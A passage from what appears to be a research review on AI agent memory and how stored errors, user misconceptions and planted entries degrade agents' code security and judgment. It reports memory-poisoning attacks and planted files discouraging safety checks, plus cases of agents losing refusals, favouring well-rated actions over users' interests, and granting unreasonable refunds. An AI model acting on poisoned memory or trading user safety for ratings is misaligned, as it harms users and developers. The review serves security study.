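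The paper illustrates this with an agent that must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Among ten similar attempts, two used warnings, with an average reward of 0.65. With $c = 0.5$, warnings score $0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19$ and plans score 0.84, so the agent looks at its failures and notes, among other things, that it has to pick up the object before heating it. After the task it discards the note but stores the new trajectory, so an error in the note could still influence later lessons.

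The table shows the share of test tasks each agent solved after ten rounds. I calculated the rows for single models and the column for no memory from the paper's results on each benchmark.

| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0% | 35.6% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5% | 59.6% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 67.5% |
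| Gemma-4-31B-it | 53.4% | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| All three | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence did best overall. Agents that stored abstractions did worse than agents that stored trajectories in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but they beat the agent without memory in all nine. The paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, therefore fits only the comparison between memory designs. Some other methods did worse than no memory. With Llama-4-Scout, ExpeL, an older method that also stores lessons from past runs, solved 7.2% of the household chores, compared with 29.3% without memory.

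Anti-Persistence's lead depends partly on its settings. In tests with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the researchers varied four of them, and the default gave the highest score every time. One setting controls how quickly the agent discounts older feedback. Changing it from 0.998 to 0.990 cut success on WebShop from 54.0% to 44.7%, below the 50.7% the same model reached by storing trajectories alone.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing agents that stored their lessons for later tasks with agents that wrote lessons in the same way but discarded them.

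| Model and benchmark | Success with lessons discarded | Success with lessons kept | Gain from discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

Qwen3-Coder-Next gained less than Llama-4-Scout from discarding its lessons on both benchmarks, the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models amplified stored errors more. This may be partly because Qwen3-Coder-Next already solved over 90% of tasks on ALFWorld and had little room to improve. Keeping lessons on ALFWorld increased failures by a larger factor for Qwen3-Coder-Next, making them 1.8 times as common, compared with 1.6 times for Llama-4-Scout. On WebShop, the increase was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, at about 1.15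 times compared with 1.23 times.

The main results don't fit the rule either. Gemma-4-31B-it, which scored highest of the three models when run without memory, did slightly better with both kinds of entry than with trajectories alone. Llama-4-Scout, the weakest, did ten points worse with both. Three models are too few to establish the opposite rule, that performance drops more in weaker models, especially since these three come from different developers and differ in more than ability.

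### Whether wrong lessons explain the loss

Discarding lessons could help because the lessons are wrong, or because even sound lessons distract an agent when they don't fit the task. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong lessons on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate by writing code. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks, with both skills in a pair covering the same topic but one giving a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones.

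With the incorrect skills, the agent therefore completed about one fewer task out of 30 than it did with no skills. The difference between having correct skills and having none was larger. This is one of the few experiments here that compare a wrong entry with no entry, and it shows hardly any amplification. But it is very small and measures only whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that followed a bad rule and still finished, as with the certificate preference, would count as a success.

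A test on WebShop suggests that distraction matters too. When GPT-5.5 assessed each new skill before the agent could store it, the success rate of an agent that stored abstractions rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers then gave the approved skills to an agent using Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The set of skills was frozen, so wrong skills could not multiply in it. GPT-5.5 may have missed some errors, or the skills may have crowded out advice better suited to the task. The paper has no estimate of how much these percentages would vary if the test were repeated.

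Deleting poor lessons after they were stored didn't reliably help. The researchers adapted AutoRefine, a method that scores each stored skill by how often it appears in successful runs, and deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of well-used skills every two rounds. Compared with simply storing abstractions, their version did better in one of six combinations tested with Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Coder-Next, tied in one and did worse in four. It also retrieved and wrote skills differently, so the deletions may not explain these results.

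If errors were compounding, performance should decline from round to round. Llama-4-Scout's performance did decline when the agent stored both trajectories and abstractions, most clearly on ScienceWorld. But with abstractions in memory, Llama-4-Scout made little more than one model call per ScienceWorld task, compared with about five when it stored only trajectories. The agent may have been giving up almost immediately, which would lower its success rate even if it copied no errors. The other models didn't show a general decline.

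The comparison of flagged abstractions described earlier is still the best sign that errors reproduce. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, where discarding lessons also helped most. This could be because old errors were producing new ones, or because Llama-4-Scout wrote poor lessons on that benchmark regardless of what it had read before.

### When the stored error is a user's opinion

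An agent's memory can also contain the user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer had language models write conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. They then asked a model a related question with a known answer, giving it either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted.

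Their main measure is how often the model switches to the user's wrong answer on questions it answered correctly without any context. Every condition contains the same misconception, so the difference in this rate between the memory and full-conversation conditions shows what the memory system adds.

GPT-5.2 answered 94.8% of the moral questions correctly with no context, 89.7% with the full conversation, 78.6% with Zep, 62.3% with MemOS and 55.7% with Mem0. The questions had two options, so 55.7% is close to guessing. Accuracy on science and medicine fell much less, from 87.9% to about 86% with all three systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also affected on the moral questions. It switched to the user's answer 40.2% of the time with Mem0, compared with 1.6% with the full conversation.

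Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to how the systems condense conversations. On the moral questions, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 short memories per conversation. It tended to keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's reply. When the researchers had the assistant push back against the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate of switching fell from 24.8% to 15.7% under Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% under Mem0. When the user then accepted the correction, the rate under Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

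The certificate preference loses its context in the same way. If Mem0's behaviour is typical, the entry might leave out a warning the agent gave at the time, but it would probably include the developer's own remark that the setting is only for today.

Memory can correct a model as well as mislead it. When the model's first answer was wrong and the user's opinion was right, stored memories led the model to the right answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases. In science cases, they did so around 40% of the time, about the same rate as with the full conversation.

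*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its tests of objective facts, adding Mem0 lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points in each of four sets of results. The tests compared Mem0 with no memory, so the model might also have lost some of that accuracy if it had simply read the earlier conversation.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the product. Zep has answered Writer's criticism by citing Writer's own results on a different test, which measures how often an answer relies on a preference that shouldn't affect it. With GPT-5.2, this happened 21.1% of the time with no context, 55.7% with the full conversation, 57.9% with Zep and 87.3% with Mem0. Zep's rate was thus only 2.2 points higher than the full conversation's. Zep makes the same argument about moral reasoning, citing a Writer result in which GPT-5.2's rate of switched judgments with Zep was indistinguishable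 from zero. Zep has an obvious interest in these comparisons, and on the moral questions described above, GPT-5.2 was still 11 points less accurate with Zep than with the full conversation.

### When memory of past success weakens caution

A memory entry may also do harm without containing an error. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes strategies from its past attempts and uses them on new tasks. They ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. Then they asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies it had written.

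The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. It produced the harmful code for 20.6% of requests when it had the strategies, up from 0.6%. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, and nobody had planted anything in the agent's memory.

The cause isn't clear. The strategies may have taught the agent to put finishing the task first. But the experiment compared the agent with memory to the agent without it, so a long passage of unrelated technical text might have had a similar effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, which suggests it had been deferring to the memories to some extent.

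The researchers also tested whether agents would pick up bad habits from actions that had earned good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring replies had received good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the seven models acted this way without the history. With it, they chose the action that had worked before over the user's or the company's interests in 71.8% of cases on average. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. Both were among the strongest models tested, which is a further reason to doubt a simple link between this behavior and ability.

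These histories were written to mislead, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. In a more natural test, a customer-service agent using Qwen2.5-72B built up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Every ten conversations, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until the sixtieth conversation and then suddenly got much worse. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

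That is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing one stored experience causing a series of later errors. It is a single run with ten test requests at each point, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Shao and colleagues also tested code that agents save as tools and reuse. In each of 25 cases, an agent first received a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and could save the tool it wrote. The second task was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file path designed to write outside the folder. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, according to a judge model. In about half of those, the saved tool was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The test had no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for the second task, and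 those agents might have left out the same checks.

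## Experiments on stored guidance and the security of generated code

Most of the experiments so far counted completed tasks, so they would not detect most of the harm in the certificate example. In two studies from 2026, researchers stored insecure guidance and then tested the generated code for vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues gave chat assistants one insecure preference at a time, and every assistant wrote vulnerable code more often. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave coding agents a project memory file that discouraged safety checks, and found no consistent effect. Other experiments, which used insecure code instead of insecure advice, help explain the difference.

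### One insecure preference per task

Chen and colleagues imagine a developer who asks an assistant to remember a shortcut that makes debugging easier, without realising it is unsafe. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (Gemini 2.5 Flash) from 1 July to 6 August 2025, and Qwen (Qwen-3.5-Plus) and Grok (Grok-4.2) from 24 March to 15 May 2026. The ChatGPT and Gemini results were almost a year old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

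The tasks came from two public benchmarks, SALLM and CWEval. SALLM has 100 Python tasks covering 45 types of software weakness from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The researchers took 94 tasks from CWEval: 31 in C, 23 in JavaScript, 21 in C++ and 19 in Go. Both benchmarks test whether a program works and whether it is secure.

The researchers based each preference on an insecure solution to the task. A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, identified what made the solution insecure. Two of the researchers corrected its answers and put the result into a fixed sentence of the form "Please remember that I prefer ... for ease of debugging". Once the assistant had stored the preference, it wrote three programs for that task in separate sessions. The researchers then deleted the entry before starting the next task. For comparison, the assistant also wrote three programs per task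 with memory switched off.

One task asks for a function that compares a certificate's hash with a known value. These are the lines where ChatGPT computed the hash:

```python
# Memory off
cert_hash = hashlib.sha256(certificate.encode()).hexdigest()

# With a stored preference for hashlib.sha1()
computed_hash = hashlib.sha1(certificate.encode('utf-8')).hexdigest()
```

Both lines run without errors. But researchers have shown they can construct two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash, so developers should no longer use SHA-1 where security depends on it.

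The vulnerability rate in this study, Vul@$k$, is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs, drawn from the three, fails the security tests. If $c$ of the three programs are vulnerable, the task scores

$$\text{Vul@}k = 1 - \binom{3-c}{k}\Big/\binom{3}{k}.$$

A task with one vulnerable program out of three scores 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for $k$ = 1, 2 and 3. Chen and colleagues average the three scores, which gives this task 2/3. Their averages are therefore somewhat higher than the share of vulnerable programs, but the two measures rose by similar amounts. On Python, ChatGPT's average rose by 13.8 percentage points, and its share of vulnerable programs rose by 14.7 points, from 54.3% to 69.0%.

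The table shows the average vulnerability rate without and with the stored preference.

| Assistant | Python | C | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59.5% → 73.3% | 48.8% → 59.5% | 56.6% → 75.1% | 49.3% → 75.4% |
| Gemini | 62.7% → 74.0% | 86.4% → 92.9% | 93.1% → 100% | 82.6% → 88.4% |
| Qwen | 61.4% → 64.1% | 38.3% → 74.3% | 47.6% → 82.0% | 59.4% → 91.3% |
| Grok | 64.0% → 68.7% | 49.4% → 89.3% | about 60% → 93.7% | 51.2% → 91.3% |

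On Go, the rate rose from 52.0% to 81.9% for ChatGPT, from 76.0% to 86.0% for Gemini and from 48.5% to 98.8% for Qwen. Across all languages and assistants, the increases ranged from 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points.

Qwen had both the smallest increase, on Python, and the largest, on Go. The Python tasks came from a different benchmark, so the language may not explain the small increase, and an increase of 2.7 points could also be chance. There were only 19 Go tasks, so each one moves the rate by about five points. Gemini's increases in C and C++ look modest partly because most of its code in those languages was already vulnerable.

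Because these figures compare the same assistant with and without the entry, they can be used to estimate how much memory amplifies an error. If a developer gave ChatGPT ten later Python tasks that all matched a stored preference as closely as these did, it would write about 6.9 vulnerable programs instead of 5.4. An error made once and forgotten affects one program, so the entry would need about seven closely matching tasks to add more than one vulnerable program. For Qwen on Go, where the share of vulnerable programs rose from 43.9% to 96.5%, two tasks would be enough.

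Real memory entries will often match later tasks less closely than these preferences, each of which named a mistake that could easily arise in its own task. The comparison also lacks a condition with only a harmless entry in memory, so some of the effect may come from storing any preference at all. Results vary widely between languages and assistants, so a single estimate of the damage would be unreliable.

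Changes in functional correctness varied by model and language. With a preference stored, the average pass rate on Python rose by 4.1 points for ChatGPT and 3.3 for Gemini, but fell by 7.0 for Qwen and 3.8 for Grok. Gemini's pass rate on Go fell by almost ten points. A team that looked only at ordinary test results could have concluded that memory was improving ChatGPT's Python code, even though more of that code was vulnerable.

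### New weaknesses and attempts at correction

With memory off, each assistant produced weaknesses from 31 of the 45 CWE classes on the Python tasks. With the preferences stored, the number rose to 39 for ChatGPT, 37 for Gemini and Grok, and 36 for Qwen. Most of the new classes involved encryption, key management, security settings or certificate checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants normally handle these areas well because public code follows standard secure practices there and safety training may reinforce those practices.

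The researchers stored a separate preference for every task, so a different entry prompted each new class of weakness, and no single entry caused them all. The result shows that a stored preference can make an assistant write a kind of vulnerability it would otherwise avoid. This applies to the certificate example, where the agent would probably have left verification on if nobody had told it otherwise.

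The researchers also tested whether a later message would replace the insecure entry in ChatGPT and Gemini. After storing a preference for `hashlib.sha1()`, for instance, they tried three follow-ups: a preference for `pickle.loads()`, one for `hashlib` in general, and one against using `hashlib.sha1()`. Neither assistant replaced the original entry after the first two kinds of message. When the message contradicted the entry, ChatGPT replaced it every time, while Gemini kept both entries.

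Chen and colleagues conclude that insecure memories are hard to overwrite, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A preference for `pickle.loads()`, which loads saved Python objects, doesn't conflict with a preference for SHA-1, so an assistant should keep both. Only the contradiction clearly withdrew the original preference, and it worked for ChatGPT. It largely worked for Gemini too, whose vulnerability rate returned to about the level without memory even though the old entry was still there. It is harder for a developer to know that an insecure preference has been stored and needs contradicting.

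Rewording the task made little difference. The researchers took 17 tasks on which ChatGPT wrote vulnerable code only when the preference was in memory, and had DeepSeek-R1 rephrase each one three times. ChatGPT's average vulnerability rate was 92.8% with the original wording and between 88.2% and 92.2% with the rephrased versions. Gemini's rate fell from 98.4% to around 89% on 14 tasks. Some drop is likely even if wording has no effect, because the researchers chose these tasks for the vulnerable code they produced with the original wording.

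These were still the same tasks in different words. Chen and colleagues argue that an entry can also affect other tasks where the same mistake is likely. For example, a preference for `eval()`, which runs text as code, could affect any task in which a program has to interpret user input. They illustrate this with two tasks but don't measure how often it happens.

Adding neutral preferences didn't reduce the effect of the insecure one. ChatGPT's vulnerability rate on Python stayed between 73% and 74% as the researchers added up to 14 neutral preferences, such as using type hints or keeping functions under 30 lines. But none of these concerned security, so none conflicted with the insecure preference. In the experiments on invented company figures described earlier, by contrast, true and false records contained conflicting answers to the same question.

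### The same preference in memory and in the prompt

An insecure program does less damage if the assistant points out the problem, so two of the researchers read all 300 Python outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini in each condition. They noted whether the vulnerable ones included a specific security warning and whether any output mentioned the stored preference. They then repeated the test with the preference in the user's prompt instead of memory.

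| Assistant and location of preference | Vulnerable outputs | Share of these with a warning | Vulnerable without a warning, share of all outputs | Outputs mentioning the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, none | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% | 2.3% |
| ChatGPT, prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% | 56.3% |
| Gemini, none | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini, memory | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% | 10.3% |
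| Gemini, prompt | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% | 57.3% |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. For ChatGPT with memory, $0.640 \times (1 - 0.276) \approx 0.46$.

The warning rate rose slightly for both assistants, but Chen and colleagues say that memory weakens their tendency to warn. They cite a "risk-warning gap", which is the rise in the vulnerability rate minus the rise in the warning rate. The gap is 5.4 points for ChatGPT (11.0 minus 5.6) and 14.0 points for Gemini. This difference has no clear meaning, because the vulnerability rate is a share of all outputs, while the warning rate is a share of the vulnerable ones.

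The practical concern remains despite this objection. Vulnerable code without a warning grew from about 41% to 46% of ChatGPT's outputs, and from about 47% to 60% of Gemini's. A slightly larger share of vulnerable programs came with warnings, but not enough to offset the increase in vulnerable programs.

In individual cases, a stored preference could also remove a warning. One task told the assistant to load a configuration with `pickle`, which can run an attacker's code when it opens an untrusted file. Gemini used `pickle` both with and without a stored preference for it, but warned about the danger only without one. In another case, ChatGPT did not follow a stored preference for comparing signatures with `==`. It mentioned the preference in a comment but used the safer comparison function.

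A preference in the prompt also led to more vulnerable code, but the assistants usually warned about it, and vulnerable code without a warning fell to about half the level seen with no preference. Putting the preference in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, produced results between those for a stored preference and those for one in the prompt. Against a separate baseline, unwarned vulnerable code fell from about 40% to 35% of outputs for ChatGPT and from about 41% to 36% for Gemini.

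For these two assistants, memory made the errors both more frequent and harder to notice. A user who stored a risky preference weeks ago may not remember it, unlike one who has just typed it, and the assistant is unlikely to mention it. The study doesn't show why the assistants behave this way, but they may treat a preference in memory as already settled and one in the current message as something to respond to.

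The exact percentages need some caution. The vulnerability rates in this part of the study are lower than in the main test, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. For example, 64.0% of ChatGPT's Python programs were vulnerable with memory here, compared with 69.0% in the main test. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models, and the researchers didn't repeat the warning test with Qwen or Grok.

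### A project memory file that discourages checks

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested coding agents in real repositories. They assumed an attacker who could change the project memory file, for example through a pull request, but not the developer's request or the rest of the code. The attacker wants the agent to write working code that contains a vulnerability. The study didn't measure other attacks, in which planted entries make an agent run commands or leak data.

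The tasks came from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. The researchers chose 36 tasks, three for each of 12 CWE classes. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

For each CWE class, the researchers wrote two versions of a file that presented defensive checks as bad engineering without using the word "security". The reasoning in both was that internal code should trust the values it receives, because only the component that first admits data should validate it. In C and C++, such a check is often all that stops a program from reading or writing outside its memory. The milder version presented this reasoning as guidance in about 400 words. The forceful version was 600 to 700 words long, described an unnecessary check as "a betrayal of the architecture",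 and made passing the unit tests the only standard of correctness.

Each agent did every task once with no file, once with the mild version and once with the forceful one. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the original vulnerable code no longer triggered the fault. Qwen lacked a result in at least one condition for six tasks, mostly because it ran out of time, so the researchers left those tasks out of its comparison.

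With the malicious file, the share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, rising in four of the six comparisons. No change was larger than three tasks, and the researchers calculate that a shift of fewer than six can't be distinguished from chance.

They then compared each completion written with a file to the same agent's completion of that task without one. In 30 of the 204 pairs, only one of the two was secure. It was the one without the file in 15 pairs and the one with the file in the other 15. If the file were steering agents towards insecure code, the completion without it should have been the secure one more often.

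Each agent ran only once per task and condition, so the small changes for individual agents are hard to interpret. Pooling the pairs gives a more informative estimate of the average effect. If the pairs were independent, its margin of error would be about $1.96\sqrt{30}/204$, or five percentage points either way. The real margin is wider, because the two versions share one baseline run and all three agents worked on the same tasks. An average drop of 30 points, similar in size to the increases in vulnerability that Chen and colleagues found for Qwen and Grok in C, would still have been hard to miss, but a drop of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

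The agents differed much more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks", and warned that a malformed input could still crash the program. That completion was insecure, while the one written without the file was secure. A developer who read the message would have known what had gone wrong and where the instruction came from.

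With Qwen and DeepSeek, OpenCode rarely named the file in its final message. It named the file much more often in its reasoning, which a developer may never open. DeepSeek's reasoning described the forceful version of the file as an attack in a third of sessions, but never described the mild version that way. This could be a problem for reviewers, because the mild version is also more likely to look like an ordinary team convention.

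Agents that called the file an attack didn't reliably write secure code. On one task, DeepSeek described the file as "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code" and decided to ignore it, but still wrote insecure code, although its code for the same task without the file had been secure. An agent called the file an attack in 18 sessions. Compared with the runs without the file, the code changed from secure to insecure in three of these sessions and from insecure to secure in two. The agent mentioned the file in its final message in only four of the 18.

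With one run per task, the study can't show whether the three losses occurred because the agents obeyed a file they had recognised as malicious. About one pair in seven differed in security anyway, in either direction, and an agent can reject a bad instruction and then omit a check for unrelated reasons.

### When the insecure guidance is code

An agent can also learn insecure practices from code in the repository itself, such as the payment client with verification turned off. Earlier studies found that code models reproduce defects from surrounding code, and that adding a secure or vulnerable function to the prompt changes the security of GitHub Copilot's completions.

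Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that current agents still copy vulnerabilities from existing code. They built 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked the agent to write the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the repository had the necessary safety check in only one of them. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol read the similar code and included a bounds check only when that code had one.

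The researchers ran five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, five times on each task. On average, the share of secure completions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 42% of its completions secure when the similar code was insecure and 91% otherwise.

This gap compares bad examples with good ones, so it overstates the harm of bad examples compared with having none. In a second test, which helps to separate the two effects, three agents wrote 96 web applications in repositories where the neighbouring applications were secure, insecure or absent. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effects were probably smaller here because the agents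 didn't need the neighbouring code to do the task.

When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the structure and style of the existing services, insecure neighbouring code did more harm and secure neighbouring code helped more. For GLM 5.3, the loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. The researchers put this instruction in the prompt, but a team might well keep a similar line in a project memory file. A colleague reviewing that line would find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the code it refers to.

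In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which parts of a repository affect the security of generated code, using 145 tasks built from publicly reported vulnerabilities. One task comes from an image library whose GIF reader could crash on an image with zero width, although other readers in the library checked for this. When GPT-5.4 was given context without such a check, it wrote code that passed every functional test but still crashed on zero-width images. When the context included the check from another reader, GPT-5.4 copied it and wrote secure code in every run.

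Adding one insecure example to the context raised the share of code that worked but was exploitable by 6.3 percentage points, even when the model could also see a proper safeguard. Removing the safeguard lowered the share of correct and secure code by up to 8.1 percentage points. In ordinary agent runs, the agent came across the relevant safeguard only 27% to 36% of the time. For 74 of the 145 tasks, the repository already contained other code with the same weakness.

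Retrieved examples can have a much larger effect on weaker models. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested three small open models that look up example code before writing their own. They planted a vulnerable example for each of 85 tasks in Java and C, and the models each reproduced the intended weakness in 68 to 79 outputs. Code Llama 13B did so in 79, compared with 25 when it retrieved clean examples.

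A language model judged these outputs, and the exact numbers depend on the judge. For one model, the main judge found the weakness in 68 of 85 outputs, while a second judge found it in all 85. On 50 tasks for which nobody had written a planted example, the model retrieved one written for another task in eight cases and reproduced the weakness in six. An entry that is very harmful on the task it fits may therefore do little on other tasks, because it isn't retrieved.

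### Why the results differ

The studies that stored insecure material differ in almost every part of their design, and no one has yet varied these parts one at a time.

| | Chen and colleagues | Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gadey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored item | One preference for an insecure pattern | A file of general guidance | A vulnerable code example |
| Fit to the task | Drawn from an insecure solution to that task | Written for the task's CWE class | Written for that task |
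| System | Chat assistants | Coding agents | Small models with example retrieval |
| Work | Isolated programs | Missing code in real repositories | Isolated functions |
| Amount of testing | 194 tasks, three programs each per condition | 36 tasks, one run each per condition | 85 tasks, one output each per condition |
| Main result | Vulnerability rate up by 2.7 to 50.3 points | Secure completions changed by −8 to +6 points | Weakness in 79 outputs instead of 25 (Code Llama) |

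The fit between the stored item and the task is probably an important part of the explanation. To follow a preference for `hashlib.sha1()`, the assistant only has to replace one function name with another. A rule that internal code should trust its caller is much vaguer. The agent has to decide whether the missing code counts as internal, which checks the rule covers, and whether the caller has validated the data. It can follow the rule in spirit and still keep the one check that matters. The experiments with code also support this explanation, because an insecure example next to a similar task is specific and easy to copy.

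Newer models are a less convincing explanation. Santos de Moura and colleagues used more recent models than Chen and colleagues, and a modern agent may be better at recognising bad advice. But in Chen and colleagues' results, the two assistants tested in 2026 had larger increases than the two tested in 2025 in C, C++ and JavaScript, though smaller ones in Python. Sun and colleagues also found strong copying with some of the newest models available. Even if newer models are better at resisting bad guidance, they don't seem to be better at resisting bad code.

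The setting could also matter. A chat assistant writing an isolated program sees little beyond the request and the stored preference. A coding agent can see how the rest of the project handles the same problem, and if the surrounding code checks its inputs, the agent may follow those examples rather than a file that instructs it not to. The results from Sun and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues make this plausible. However, in the experiment on stale instruction files described earlier, agents followed the file even when they saw that the code contradicted it. Those files concerned conventions such as how to print progress messages, and agents may be less willing to follow an instruction to leave out a safety check.

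The guidance also differed in tone. Chen and colleagues' preferences came from the user in one sentence, with a believable reason, while the project memory files argued at length against ordinary good practice, and some agents noticed. Santos de Moura and colleagues think their set-up favoured the attacker in other respects, because theirs was the only instruction file in the repository. They didn't include a harmless file for comparison, so having any guidance at all may also have made the agents more careful and hidden some of the damage.

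Running each task once leaves random variation that explains why the results for individual agents are so uneven, but that variation can't easily hide an effect as large as the biggest ones in Chen and colleagues' study. The two studies could both be right about what they tested. Neither tested the certificate example, in which a coding agent stores a short, specific and insecure preference and then works on a real repository. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the preference would make `verify=False` more likely. The rest of the repository could make it more or less likely, depending on whether its existing clients verify certificates.

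## Attack tests: planted memory entries and the actions that follow

In the tests of malicious project memory files, the attacker's text was already in place when the agent started work. A real attacker also has to get the text into memory, and it has to stay there until a task comes up in which the agent acts on it. Researchers who test these attacks measure up to three separate rates:

- The entry rate is the share of attempts in which the agent stores the attacker's text.
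- The survival rate is the share of planted entries still in memory after later sessions.
- The action rate is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the entry tells it to do.

The overall risk can be low even when the action rate is high. If an agent stored one malicious note in a hundred and acted on stored notes 80% of the time, fewer than one attempt in a hundred would succeed. Papers often call the action rate the "attack success rate", but some calculate it over all trials while others include only those in which the agent had stored the entry.

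### A demonstration on Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco put endorsements of insecure practices into the notes that Claude Code keeps for itself. They then asked the agent where to store an API key, the secret a program uses to identify itself to an outside service. Claude Code recommended writing the key into a source file and committing it to version control, where anyone with access to the repository could copy it. It advised against safer options such as environment variables, offered to create the files, and gave no warning. The compromise affected every project on the machine and survived a restart.

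As in the certificate example, the agent presented an insecure shortcut as normal practice because of something in its memory. Cisco reports only one conversation about the key, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Cisco also describes what an uncompromised assistant should recommend, but doesn't show Claude Code's answer to the same question when its notes are clean.

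In the demonstration, the developer had to work in an untrusted repository and approve the installation of a malicious dependency, a package of outside code that the project relies on. That package then changed the notes, so the demonstration doesn't show that an attacker can prompt Claude Code to store bad advice.

In the version Cisco tested, the harness put the notes into the system prompt, where the model treated them as highly authoritative. Anthropic responded by keeping the notes out of the system prompt in version 2.1.50, released on 20 February 2026 according to *Claude Code v2.1.50* (2026). The model still receives the notes, so a false one can still influence it, though probably less strongly. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the problem but gives no before-and-after measurements.

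Anthropic also said that it treats the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, so any program running under that account may change Claude Code's settings and memories. It considers users responsible for vetting the dependencies they install.

A good argument for this position is that a malicious program with the developer's permissions could steal the API key or edit the source code without touching the agent's memory. But altered notes can outlast the project they came from. A developer may delete the suspicious repository and think the problem is over while the agent keeps giving bad advice in other projects. In Cisco's test, Claude Code itself had offered to install the packages, and a developer may check a trusted assistant's suggestion less carefully.

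*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, calls the change the right fix for the path Cisco found, but asks how many other tools still trust their stored context by default. A member of the Cisco team wrote the post, so it isn't an independent assessment. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, says that one poisoned entry can spread between users. Cisco's own account lists this as a danger, but describes a demonstration on only one user's machine.

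### Getting a false entry into memory

In early exploration for *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) rarely got Claude Code and Codex to rewrite their trusted memory files through instructions in outside content. They suggest that the agents treat memory files as more privileged than such content. They don't report how often the attempts succeeded, and in their main experiments they planted the entries themselves. An attacker might not need to persuade the agent, because developers often copy project memory files from public repositories, along with any instructions the files contain.

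A more skilled attacker can do much better. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested personal agents that read a user's email and keep a memory. Each inbox contained harmless emails and one from the attacker, who got a single attempt and no feedback. Five simple, hand-written attacks never got an entry into memory when the agent ran on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then trained a model to write the attacker's emails, with these results over 56 test cases:

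| Model and reason for checking email | Entry stored | Reply gave nothing away | Later behaviour affected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, on a schedule | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
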